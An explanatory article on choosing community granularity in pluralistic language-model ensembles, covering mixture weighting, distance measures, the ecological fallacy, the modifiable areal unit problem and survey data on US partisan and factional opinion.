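# How finely to divide communities in pluralistic language model ensembles

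## How an ensemble turns communities into answers

A pluralistic ensemble is a set of language models, or of personas written as prompts for a single model, in which each member represents a community and a rule combines the members' outputs into one answer. Researchers build such ensembles for value-laden questions, on which people hold several views but a model trained on averaged preferences tends to give only one. A community can be a party, a country, a religion, an internet forum or a combination of age, sex and race, and the choice sets the ensemble's granularity, or how finely it divides the population it represents.

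Opinion on abortion shows how much the choice of communities matters. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 8,512 American adults in January 2026. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that 60% want abortion legal in all or most cases. An ensemble with the two parties as its communities would have one voice at 36% (Republicans and people who lean Republican) and one at 84% (Democrats and people who lean Democratic), and their plain average is again 60%. A Pew fact sheet on the same survey also divides each party by ideology. Support is 26% among conservative Republicans, 53% among moderate and liberal Republicans, 77% among conservative and moderate Democrats, and 93% among liberal Democrats. The average of these four is only two points higher, but the ensemble now has a Republican voice with majority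 support for legal abortion.

Dividing communities by nation gives a different spread of answers. Pew Research Center's *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe* (2024) covers 27 places, and in most of them a majority supports legal abortion. Support was 95% in Sweden, 87% in France and 81% in Japan, according to ThePrint, and 59% in India and 8% in Nigeria, according to Church Times. An ensemble that weighted these five countries equally would answer 66%. Weighting them by population would lower the answer to near India's 59%, because most of the people in the five countries live in India.

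Crossing two parties, five age bands and five racial or ethnic groups produces fifty voices, one for each combination, such as Hispanic Democrats under 30. Each combination, with one value on each trait, is called a cell. According to Pew Research Center, 71% of Black adults and 36% of Republicans favour legal abortion, but a designer cannot work out the views of Black Republicans from those two figures. A trait can also matter more in some groups than in others. Two-thirds of Republican men want abortion illegal in all or most cases, compared with 58% of Republican women, while Democratic men and women differ by two points. However, crossing traits leaves little data for some cells. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports roughly thirty Black Republicans in one wave of a major US panel.

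### Three aims

How a system should handle such differences depends on its purpose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, and most later work uses its terms.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A response is Overton pluralistic if it covers every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. On abortion, such a response would set out the main positions but need not give percentages. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and setting this range badly leads to false balance.

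Steerable pluralism means that the system adopts a requested perspective, such as that of a conservative Republican, and stays faithful to it. If the requested attribute is too broad, the answer can erase the differences among the people who share it.

Distributional pluralism means the system gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If the population is American adults, the system would answer a question about abortion with "legal in all or most cases" about 60% of the time. Developers must state which population they are using, and the system reproduces that population's common opinions in proportion, even harmful ones.

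How finely communities are divided matters differently for each aim. Overton coverage needs only one community, of any size, to raise each position. Steering fails if no member of the ensemble resembles the requested group. Matching a distribution requires the right opinions and the right size for every community. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that an aim is incomplete until its designers name the people who define success, because a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets even within the same survey. Sorting the literature by aim and reference group, they found 4 entries for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. None of the Overton entries concerned a particular country or subgroup.

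### Modular Pluralism, step by step

The approach dates from *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), which connected a general-purpose language model to a pool of small community models and used the pool for all three aims.

The team started with six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning social media posts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on each collection by training it to predict the next word of the community's texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models were not trained on community members' poll answers.

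Each community model writes a comment on the question, then the general-purpose model reads the comments and produces the final output. The general-purpose model can be a commercial product whose weights outsiders cannot change, but the distributional mode needs access to the probabilities it assigns to words.

For an Overton response, the main model receives all the comments together and summarises them. The summary is selective. About half of the comments left a recognisable trace in the final text, and about a third of its sentences had no basis in any comment. For a steered response, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and writes its answer with that comment in view. For a distribution, it reads one comment at a time, and the researchers record the probability it then gives to each answer option. A weighted average combines the results:

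d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the main model's response distribution after it has read the comment from community i, wᵢ is that community's weight, and the weights sum to one. Feng and colleagues suggest using population shares as weights, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but their experiments use equal weights by default. The ensemble design beat the simpler alternatives on most of their tests.

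*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the full calculation for one survey question from Pakistan, about whether protecting the environment should have priority even if economic growth slows and some jobs disappear.

| Comment from | Completely agree | Mostly agree | Mostly disagree | Completely disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, left | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| News, centre | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
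| News, right | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reddit, left | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Reddit, centre | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Reddit, right | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| **Mixture, equal weights** | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| **Survey in Pakistan** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The mixture is the average of each column. In four of the six rows, the option the main model rates most likely is not the one chosen in the comment. For example, the left-leaning Reddit model wrote that it would "completely agree", but the main model, given this comment, put 5% on that option and 44% on its opposite. So dᵢ is the main model's reading of a comment, which can differ a good deal from the community model's own position, and even more from a poll of the community. The developers of a rival method chose this single case, and its main model was small, so it shows that such misreadings happen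 but not how often.

### Measuring the gap to a survey

Two measures of distance recur in this literature. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two response distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

For the Pakistani mixture, the differences are 0.06, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.41. TV is half of that, about 0.205, so roughly a fifth of the answers would have to change for the mixture to match the survey.

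The Jensen–Shannon measure compares two distributions, P and Q, with their option-by-option average, M = ½(P + Q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)), gives the gap between P and M, and the same formula with Q in place of P gives the gap between Q and M. The mean of the two gaps is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD). Both are zero when P and Q are identical. In the example, with natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.03 and the distance that Wu and colleagues report is 0.177.

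TV and JSD can rank two systems differently. When the researchers gave the main model only the nationality and no comments, it predicted 0.26, 0.52, 0.12 and 0.10. This prediction is slightly worse than the ensemble's by TV (0.215 against 0.205) but slightly better by JSD (0.169 against 0.177). JSD puts more weight on misses that are large relative to the size of the option, and the ensemble gave only 9% to "mostly disagree", which 23% of Pakistani respondents chose.

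Papers also differ on whether they report the distance or the divergence, and some mix the terms. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses "distance" when describing its metrics and "divergence" in one of its comparisons. This can mislead readers because a distance of 0.177 and a divergence of 0.03 describe the same gap. The base of the logarithm also matters, since the divergence has a maximum of 1 with base 2 and about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state both the measure and the base.

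The human side of these comparisons comes from a handful of surveys.

- **The American Trends Panel** is Pew's standing panel of randomly selected US adults, recruited by post since 2018. The abortion figures above come from its 185th wave, which had a sampling error of plus or minus 1.4 points for the full sample.
- **OpinionQA**, which Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023, turns questions from that panel into a test for language models, with response distributions for groups by party, religion, race, income and other traits. One item, which *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reproduces, asks how safe from crime people's communities are; among Americans whose religion is "nothing in particular", 26% chose "very safe" and 56% "somewhat safe".
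- **GlobalOpinionQA**, by Durmus and colleagues (2023), does the same for countries, with questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The version that Feng and colleagues prepared has 2,088 questions and 28,763 pairs of a question and a country.
- **The World Values Survey** is a cross-national study of beliefs and values, whose seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Its respondent-level records let researchers work out response distributions for subgroups within a country as well as for the country as a whole.

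### Where granularity enters the formula

Dividing a population more finely changes three things in d = Σ wᵢdᵢ: the number of terms, the content of each dᵢ, and the weights. The weights are the easiest to overlook. For example, the two-party ensemble on abortion gives an answer of 60% with equal weights. If only the Democrats are split into their two ideological camps, the three voices stand at 36%, 77% and 93%, and their equally weighted average is 69%. The answer rises because Democrats now hold two-thirds of the weight instead of half, even though nobody's opinion has changed. If the two camps instead shared the Democrats' old weight in proportion to their size, the answer would stay at 60%.

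That stability holds because a population's response distribution equals the weighted sum of its groups' distributions when the groups form a partition, with every person in exactly one group, and each weight is the group's share of the population. This equality can fail when groups overlap or leave people out. In an ensemble of women, Democrats and Catholics, a Catholic woman who votes Democratic counts three times and a Protestant Republican man does not count at all. The six corpora of Modular Pluralism do not form a partition either, because the same person can read a right-leaning newspaper and post on a centrist forum. Mixing them with equal weights gives a usable average of six perspectives, but not an estimate of what any population thinks.

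Cells form a partition if each trait puts every person in exactly one category. Their weights are harder to determine, because statistical offices often publish the share of people in each category but not in each combination of categories. Wu and colleagues multiply the separate shares. For a question in Belgium, this gives Christian men aged 15 to 64 with tertiary education a weight of about 11%. The result is exact only if age and sex, education, and religion are independent of one another, which they rarely are.

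Even with a correct partition and correct weights, a model can predict the total correctly and still be wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts 50% overall, so its TV distance is zero from the population but 0.6 from each group. Trusting the group predictions because the total fits resembles the ecological fallacy, which is inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group.

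### From trained models to prompted personas

An ensemble can divide people only so finely in practice, because each community needs its own trained model. Feng and colleagues calculate that six models of seven billion parameters add about 10% to the computation required by a main model of 405 billion. By the same arithmetic, fifty would add about 86%. Each would also need its own body of text, and the team expected such texts to be hard to collect at scale.

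Later systems mostly drop the training and describe the community in a prompt. *VITAL*, a health-care benchmark by Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), replaces the community models with a pool of 60 role descriptions for one Mistral model, from which GPT-4o picks a few for each situation. Zhong and colleagues have a model invent new personas for every scenario, each with a core value, an ethical framework, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One of them is a utilitarian "Public Health Steward". A "community" in such a system need not be a group of people anyone could survey. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) keep the language model fixed and instead fit the weight of each prompted agent to survey data, country by country.

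Wu and colleagues divide communities most finely. Their system selects traits that seem relevant to the question, combines them to define groups, and has a model discard implausible combinations. This leaves 32 groups on average for each question in each country, and as many as 599. Because a single distribution per group would treat its members as if they all thought alike, the system writes up to three perspectives for each group and averages the answers.

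Adding a community by prompt takes a few lines of text and some computing time. But a model fine-tuned on a forum has been trained on the forum's text, whereas a persona prompt supplies only a label, and the rest comes from the underlying model's existing associations with it. Wu and Bodhwani call a label alone weak evidence for the distribution of opinions within a group. Wu and colleagues concede that their own method has the same weakness, since the choice of traits, the filter for implausible cells and the personas themselves all depend on the model's prior associations, and any of them may reproduce stereotypes.

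## Why one opinion profile cannot stand for a group

A prompt that contains only a group label gives an ensemble one set of views, an opinion profile, for everyone in the group. Social scientists faced a similar problem long before language models. They often had figures for areas but not for people, such as each state's percentages of immigrants and of residents who could not read, and they used correlations between these figures to draw conclusions about individuals.

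*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) checked this practice against the 1930 US census, which had both individual and group figures for 97 million people aged ten and over. Robinson calls a correlation between the characteristics of persons individual and one between the percentages of groups ecological. Both range from −1 to 1.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
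|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Across the nine divisions, the share of Black residents and the share of illiterate residents were almost perfectly correlated. Among individuals, the correlation was weak. About 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with 3% of white Americans, and most illiterate people were white.

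The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changes sign depending on whether it is measured across individuals or across divisions of the country. Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as people born in the United States, but divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Both can be true if immigrants settled mainly where the native-born population was more literate.

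Totals for an area don't show how two traits overlap. In New England, 76,000 of the 6.7 million residents aged ten and over were Black, and 244,000 were illiterate. From these totals alone, anywhere from zero to 76,000 Black residents (0% to 100%) could have been illiterate. The actual number was 4,000, or about 5%. Similarly, separate poll figures for Black adults and for Republicans don't show what Black Republicans think.

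Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

Here r is the individual correlation in the whole population, r_e is the ecological correlation, and r_w is the average individual correlation within areas. The shares of the variance in traits X and Y that lie between areas are η_X² and η_Y², which measure how strongly each trait clusters. Suppose that both shares are 9%, r is 0.20, and r_w is 0.15. The ecological correlation is then (0.20 − 0.91 × 0.15) / 0.09, or about 0.71. When traits cluster weakly, dividing by a small number turns a slight difference between r and r_w into a large ecological correlation.

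Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. Statisticians still accept the arithmetic, but few now reject all inference from group data. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, state that such inference works only if a group's behaviour does not vary from area to area with the group's share of the population. In their example, men vote at higher rates than women at both of two polling stations (75% against 69% at the first, and 50% against 25% at the second). But both sexes vote less at the second station, where men are 60% of the voters rather than 20%. Total turnout therefore falls from 70% to 40% as the share of men rises, which wrongly suggests that men vote less than women. Nobody can check the condition with area totals alone. Gnaldi and colleagues compared estimates from three standard methods of ecological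 inference with individual records for 564,405 people eligible to vote in a primary election in Palermo, and all three methods gave estimates far from the real rates.

According to Harvard Medical School, the researchers who reanalysed Robinson's data in 2009 did not dispute his calculations but thought that later readers had overinterpreted them. Gnaldi and colleagues report that, in the reanalysis, models that allowed for variation between states fitted much better and gave a substantially different account of the relationship between race and illiteracy. So even with individual data, a single national figure for a group can average over places where group membership is associated with quite different outcomes.

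### Redrawing the groups

In Robinson's table, the correlation between race and illiteracy rises from 0.773 to 0.946 when states are merged into divisions, although no person's race or literacy changes. Geographers call this dependence on the choice of areas the modifiable areal unit problem. Results can change with the size of the units (the scale problem) and with the position of their borders when the size stays the same (the zoning problem).

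The geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor made the problem widely known in 1979 with a study of Iowa's 99 counties. Across the counties, the Republican vote share and the share of older residents had a correlation of 0.3466. Openshaw and Taylor then merged the counties at random into larger zones 10,000 times, recalculating the correlation each time. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* describes a similar exercise using artificial data with the same map and starting correlation. For one of the more extreme pairs of variables, a thousand random mergers into 45 zones gave correlations between 0.15 and 0.49. With ten zones, the correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.90. Their average was still 0.22, so the main danger is relying on any one map.

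Real boundaries can have the same effect. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) correlated population density with the Democratic vote share in 2020. Across congressional districts, the correlation was almost perfectly positive in Minnesota and Louisiana and almost perfectly negative in Idaho. Idaho has only two districts, and two points always lie on a line, but they also found large differences between states when they used counties. They then reanalysed a study of the Brexit referendum using larger regions than the original. In some models, the measure of economic hardship was no longer significantly associated with support for leaving the European Union, and immigrant arrivals were negatively associated with it.

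The same arithmetic applies to groups that are not defined by geography. Suppose that four age bands of equal size (under 30, 30 to 44, 45 to 64, and 65 or over) support a policy at 40%, 60%, 60% and 40%. An ensemble with one younger and one older voice could divide them at 30, 45 or 65. If the line is at 30, the younger voice is less supportive, at 40% against 53%. At 45, both voices are at 50%. At 65, the younger voice is more supportive, at 53% against 40%. Support across the whole population is 50% in every case, so it cannot help the designer choose. Geographers find the same contrast with areas. According to *S-maup*, which proposes a statistical test for the problem, the choice of units has a negligible effect on means but a large one on variances and correlations.

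In *A classic that wasn't*, Johnston and Jones recount three reasons Openshaw and Taylor gave for why researchers might ignore the problem: it has no solution, it seems trivial, or admitting it would cast doubt on much existing work. Lee and colleagues recommend justifying the unit by theory, because their simulations gave them little confidence in checking a result against just one alternative map. For an ensemble, that means having a reason, tied to the question, to treat people under 30 rather than people under 35 as a community.

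### Three errors

In the strict sense, the ecological fallacy is inferring a relation between individuals' characteristics from a relation between group figures. A designer would commit it by observing that support for legal abortion is lower in more religious countries, and then writing personas that assume religious people in every country support it less than their less religious compatriots do. The assumption may be correct, but national totals cannot establish it, and checking it requires answers from individuals within each country.

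Giving every member the group's most common answer is a different mistake, and it can happen even when the group's figures come from individuals and are accurate. If each party's voice always gave its majority answer on abortion, the gap in support for legal abortion would grow from 48 points (36% against 84% in the Pew survey) to 100, a caricature of the real difference. The same rule can also cause flattening between groups. In Robinson's census data, most Black and most white Americans could read, so both groups would come out as fully literate and a real gap of about 14 points would vanish. The total variation distance between a group's real distribution and a profile that always gives the most common answer is one minus that answer's share. On abortion, this distance is 0.36 for Republicans and 0.16 for Democrats.

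Evaluating a model only by its population total is a mistake, because errors for different groups can cancel. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size have rates of 80% and 20%, and the model swaps them. Its prediction is 60 points too low for the first group and 60 points too high for the second, a TV of 0.6 in each, yet the total is correct. Any two predictions that average 50% would give the same total, including 100% and 0%. Errors for a small group can be hard to see in the total even if they don't cancel, since a 60-point error for a community that makes up 5% of the population moves the total by only three points. Wu and Bodhwani present the swap as a mathematical possibility, not as something they observed in a real system. Detecting it requires comparing the model's predictions with survey data for each group separately.

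### What finer groups can remove

Dividing people more finely reduces the disagreement within each group, but only up to a point. The law of total variance separates the part that groups capture from the part they miss:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

The variance in people's answers is Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)], where Y is a person's answer and G is the person's group. The first term on the right is the variance between group averages, and the second is the average variance within groups. For a yes-or-no question, a group in which a share p says yes has a variance of p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when the group splits evenly.

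The abortion figures illustrate this. The table assumes that the two parties are equal in size and that the ideological camps are sized to reproduce each party's total.

| Groups | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population | 0 | 0.240 | 0% |
| Two parties | 0.058 | 0.182 | 24% |
| Four ideological camps | 0.069 | 0.171 | 29% |

Doubling the number of voices from two to four raises the share of variance that lies between groups by only five percentage points. No single profile can represent the remaining 71%, which is disagreement among people with the same party and ideological label. Even if the system assigned each group its exact average, the mean squared error for individual members would equal the variance within groups.

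Dividing groups further never raises the within-group variance of a population, but how much it lowers that variance depends on the trait used to divide them. Dividing Democrats by ideology removes about 5% of the variance among them, while dividing them by sex removes less than 0.1%, because men and women differ by only two points. In a survey sample, small groups also differ by chance, so part of the variance that a finer division seems to explain is noise.

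The formula also explains how Robinson's individual and divisional figures can differ so much. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the between-group share is the square of the individual correlation. Race therefore accounted for about 4% of the variance in illiteracy among individuals, while a division's Black population share accounted for 89% of the variance among the nine divisions. A persona writer who had seen only the divisional figures would greatly overestimate how much can be inferred about a person from the label.

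### Predicting individual annotators

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic groups help a model predict individual judgements. Their sample contained 111,780 toxicity ratings of 22,360 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The ratings came from 5,002 American annotators, an average of about 22 per person.

The baseline was a shared language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. The researchers then inserted a layer for each demographic group between the shared model and the personal layers. For example, all annotators aged 25 to 34 passed through the same group layer. They did this separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups while keeping the group sizes the same, to see whether any gain came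 from the extra parameters rather than the demographic information.

The group layers did not significantly improve predictions over personal layers alone or layers for shuffled groups. On a 100-point accuracy measure that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, predictions for women scored 62.23 with personal layers only, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones. The corresponding scores for men were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. Results for small groups were too unstable to interpret. With only 23 non-binary annotators, scores for that group varied by six or seven points between runs.

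The baseline had already learned from each person's own ratings, so the experiment shows that gender or age added little once that history was known. These traits may still be useful when nothing else is known about a person, as is usually the case with a prompted persona, and Orlikowski and colleagues say that group traits can serve as base rates. They tested each trait separately, using a small language model and a broad notion of toxicity. They expect group layers to help more when the comments concern the annotators' own groups.

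### When a group distribution is a fair target

Describing groups is still legitimate. "36% of Republicans want abortion legal in all or most cases" describes Republicans without assigning an opinion to any particular one. A system that aims to reproduce such a distribution from individual members' answers does not commit the ecological fallacy. Wu and Bodhwani similarly consider demographic attributes most defensible for defining and auditing a reference population, not as grounds for assuming that a group has one canonical viewpoint. How far this defence applies depends on the ensemble's aim.

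The case against using a single profile is strongest for distributional pluralism, where the target is the group's response distribution. Designers still need to look beyond the average gap between predicted and actual responses. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a subgroup divides 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a system predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the system omits an answer that 10% of the subgroup gave. Matching each question separately also doesn't show how answers to different questions are related. If half of a group supports one policy and half supports another, the supporters may be the same people or entirely different people. A system that draws each answer independently can get both percentages right and still produce combinations of views that hardly anyone in the group holds.

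Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures of Overton pluralism: coverage, the share of human-supported views that the system presents, and validity, the share of its presented views that people support. One profile per party is enough to present both sides of the abortion question, because the parties have opposite majorities. But it fails on questions where every group has the same most common answer, because every profile then gives that answer and the minority position is left out. Using each group's distribution of answers would help only if the system also presents the minority position, for instance by writing several perspectives per group.

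Steerable pluralism is the hardest case, because a user who asks for a Republican view usually receives one answer rather than a distribution. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring success by how much closer the steered output is to the group than the unsteered output was. Suppose that an unsteered model supports legal abortion in 60% of its answers, matching the American public, and that the label "Republican" makes it oppose legal abortion every time. Its TV distance from real Republicans rises from 0.24 to 0.36, so it represents them better without the label. If the label "Democrat" makes it support legal abortion every time, its distance from real Democrats falls from 0.24 to 0.16. A steered answer can avoid the problem by describing the split within the party. But this doesn't help when the system uses the label to guess what a particular user thinks. Assuming that a Republican user opposes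 legal abortion would be wrong for more than one in three.

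## Political parties and ideological camps

Party was the first unit researchers tried for community models, for practical reasons. In the United States it requires only two models. Supporters of both parties publish millions of posts about politics. Pollsters regularly measure each party's share of the population, which a designer can use to weight that party's model. On questions such as abortion, party also separates Americans far more than sex does.

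### CommunityLM

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, trained one small language model on Democrats' tweets and another on Republicans' tweets, then checked both against a survey. Most Twitter users do not state their party, so the team inferred it from the politicians each user followed. Among 1.07 million active US users, it counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The team chose unequal thresholds to bring the ratio of Democrats to Republicans close to the one Pew had found on Twitter.

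These rules selected 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, about 24% of the sample. They excluded anyone who followed politicians from both parties, so the models learned only from people with one-sided political feeds.

Each model was a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4.76 million tweets. The tweets ended on 10 April 2020, when the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, began interviewing 3,080 adults. Respondents rated 16 public figures and 14 social groups from 0 to 100. For each of these 30 items, the researchers had each model complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times. A separate classifier scored every completion as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers predicted that the party whose model had the higher average score would give the higher rating in the survey.

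The predictions were right 97.33% of the time over five runs, or for about 29 of the 30 items. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right for 21. Searching the tweets for a surname and averaging the sentiment of the matches was right for 28. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model that the team prompted to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, was also right for 28. Fine-tuning got about one more item right than either of the last two methods. It may also have worked partly like a search, because in one check about two-thirds of the generated tweets already appeared in the training data.

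The best version's typical mistake was about white people, whom the two parties rated only 5.9 points apart. The test measures only which party is warmer towards someone, so a model could pass it while greatly overstating the gap or giving every member of a party the same view. Jiang and colleagues named the two-party division as a limitation and hoped to add more communities. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes training similar models for states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts.

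### What six political voices did well and badly

The six community models in *Modular Pluralism* represent three political leanings instead of two parties. *Modular Pluralism* tests steering with OpinionQA questions, for which the system must pick the most common answer in a group defined by one of eight attributes, such as party, income or region. Its accuracy was higher than the strongest alternative's by a relative 8.9% on average and 12.8% for party. For party, accuracy was 54.1% versus 47.3% with Llama-2-13B as the main model and 54.0% versus 48.5% with ChatGPT, so the system still chose the wrong answer almost half the time.

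The training texts could plausibly explain this. A comment from a model trained on right-leaning news is an obvious choice when the main model has to answer as a Republican, but none of the six models specialises in Midwesterners or people on low incomes. However, this explanation does not fit the result for political ideology, the attribute closest to the way the texts were divided. Its gain, calculated in the same way from the published scores, was only about 6%.

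The texts also came mostly from American news outlets and forums, and the results by country reflect this. Across four main models, the ensemble reduced the distance to US survey answers by 25.8% compared with the main model alone, but the distance to Nigerian answers by only 9.3%. With one of the four, the distance to Nigerian answers increased. Part of both gains may come from the prompt, which named the country for the ensemble but not for the main model alone. Against a baseline whose prompt also named the country, the gains were about 19% for the United States and 6% for Nigeria.

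Changing the weights could do little to fix this, because an answer's share in a weighted average is never larger than its largest share in any of the six distributions. If all six underestimate a view that is common in Nigeria, the mixture will too.

### Training on survey answers

A party's texts show what its supporters write, but not how many of them hold each view. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) retested Modular Pluralism on OpinionQA and found that it chose the wrong top answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for simple prompting. But it matched the full response distributions poorly, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is how far answers must move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other, so confusing "very likely" with "somewhat likely" adds less to the distance than confusing it with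 "very unlikely". The ensemble's distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from giving every option an equal share. In this retest, the main model chose one comment for each group, so the result concerns representing a party with a single comment, not with a weighted mixture of comments.

Suh and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on 3,229 Pew questions to predict each group's response distribution. Each model covers all the groups, with the group named in the prompt. The table gives the distances for Llama-2-7B, along with the distance that sampling error alone would produce.

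| Group | Prompt only | After training | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| Republicans | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| Independents | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.016 |

Predictions for independents improved even though the training data had no separate entries for them. Training on each group's full distribution of answers lowered the average distance across all groups to 0.106, from 0.173 with prompting. Training the same model on just each group's most common answer lowered it only to 0.163.

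Tuning a model towards a political camp can change its language more for one camp than for another. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) examined two ideologically tuned models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. LeftwingGPT used significantly more of the phrases that Democrats in Congress favour, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more of the Republican ones.

Newer models still predict some partisans better than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to a question about vaccine safety. The average error for Republicans was 1.4 times that for Democrats with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.7 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences between groups were smaller on a second question, so the partisan gap depends on the topic.

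### Factions inside the parties

Even a perfect party model would merge people who disagree about a great deal. In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,357 American adults into nine groups for Pew. They used cluster analysis to group people who gave similar answers to 30 questions about values and politics, and did not use party affiliation as a criterion. Figures in the table below are percentages, and the parties include people who lean towards them.

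| Group | Share of Republicans | Share of Democrats | Want a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants | See violent crime as a very big problem | Think Americans have little or no control over their financial success | Are very comfortable with "they/them" pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Apologies Right | 19 | <1 | 81 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Faith First Conservatives | 25 | 1 | 68 | 57 | 17 | 3 |
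| Unconventional Right | 19 | 5 | 51 | 45 | 24 | 11 |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 14 | 9 | 27 | 54 | 16 | 11 |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 8 | 9 | 25 | 51 | 52 | 24 |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 10 | 24 | 15 | 53 | 29 | 14 |
| Left-Out Left | 4 | 18 | 7 | 43 | 65 | 38 |
| Loyal Liberals | <1 | 21 | 3 | 19 | 33 | 69 |
| Leftward Progressives | <1 | 14 | 0 | 18 | 81 | 92 |

Republicans divide most clearly over deportation. If the Republicans in each group answered like the group as a whole, about half of the party would support a national deportation effort. A single Republican voice at 50% would be far from both the No Apologies Right (81%) and the Pragmatic and Polite Right (27%). Under the same assumption, the nine groups account for about 24% of the variance among Republicans on this question, compared with about 5% of the variance among Democrats on abortion when they were divided into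 two ideological camps.

The comparison is biased in favor of the typology, because Pew formed the groups partly from answers about immigration. Factions are also harder to model than parties, because people know whether they are Republicans but don't register as members of the Pragmatic and Polite Right, and no newspaper or forum collects that group's writing. A designer would need people's survey answers to identify the faction's members before training or checking a model of it.

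The Democratic groups divide differently from one issue to the next. On violent crime, Leftward Progressives and Loyal Liberals are close, at 18% and 19%, and far from the other two large Democratic groups. On whether people control their financial success, Leftward Progressives are closest to the Left-Out Left, while Loyal Liberals are closest to the Order and Opportunity Left. Splitting the party into a liberal and a moderate voice would capture the division on violent crime but obscure the one on financial success.

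On the right, too, neither the No Apologies Right nor Faith First Conservatives are more conservative on every issue. The No Apologies Right is more comfortable with people openly carrying guns (70% vs. 55%), but less likely to want abortion illegal in all or most cases (73% vs. 83%).

### Mixed views and non-voters

A left-right axis gives each person one position, so it cannot distinguish someone with moderate opinions from someone who holds left-wing views on some issues and right-wing views on others. Many people in the Tuned-Out Middle have mixed views of this kind. According to Pew Research Center's *Tuned-Out Middle* (2026), 74% of the group think the government is responsible for providing an adequate standard of living, close to the Order and Opportunity Left's 82%. But 47% consider same-sex marriage bad for society, compared with 34% of the Unconventional Right. A model trained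 on centrist news would probably take moderate positions on both issues, which few members of the group would recognise as their own. The 74% figure is uncertain because it comes from 114 respondents and has a margin of error of 10.4 points.

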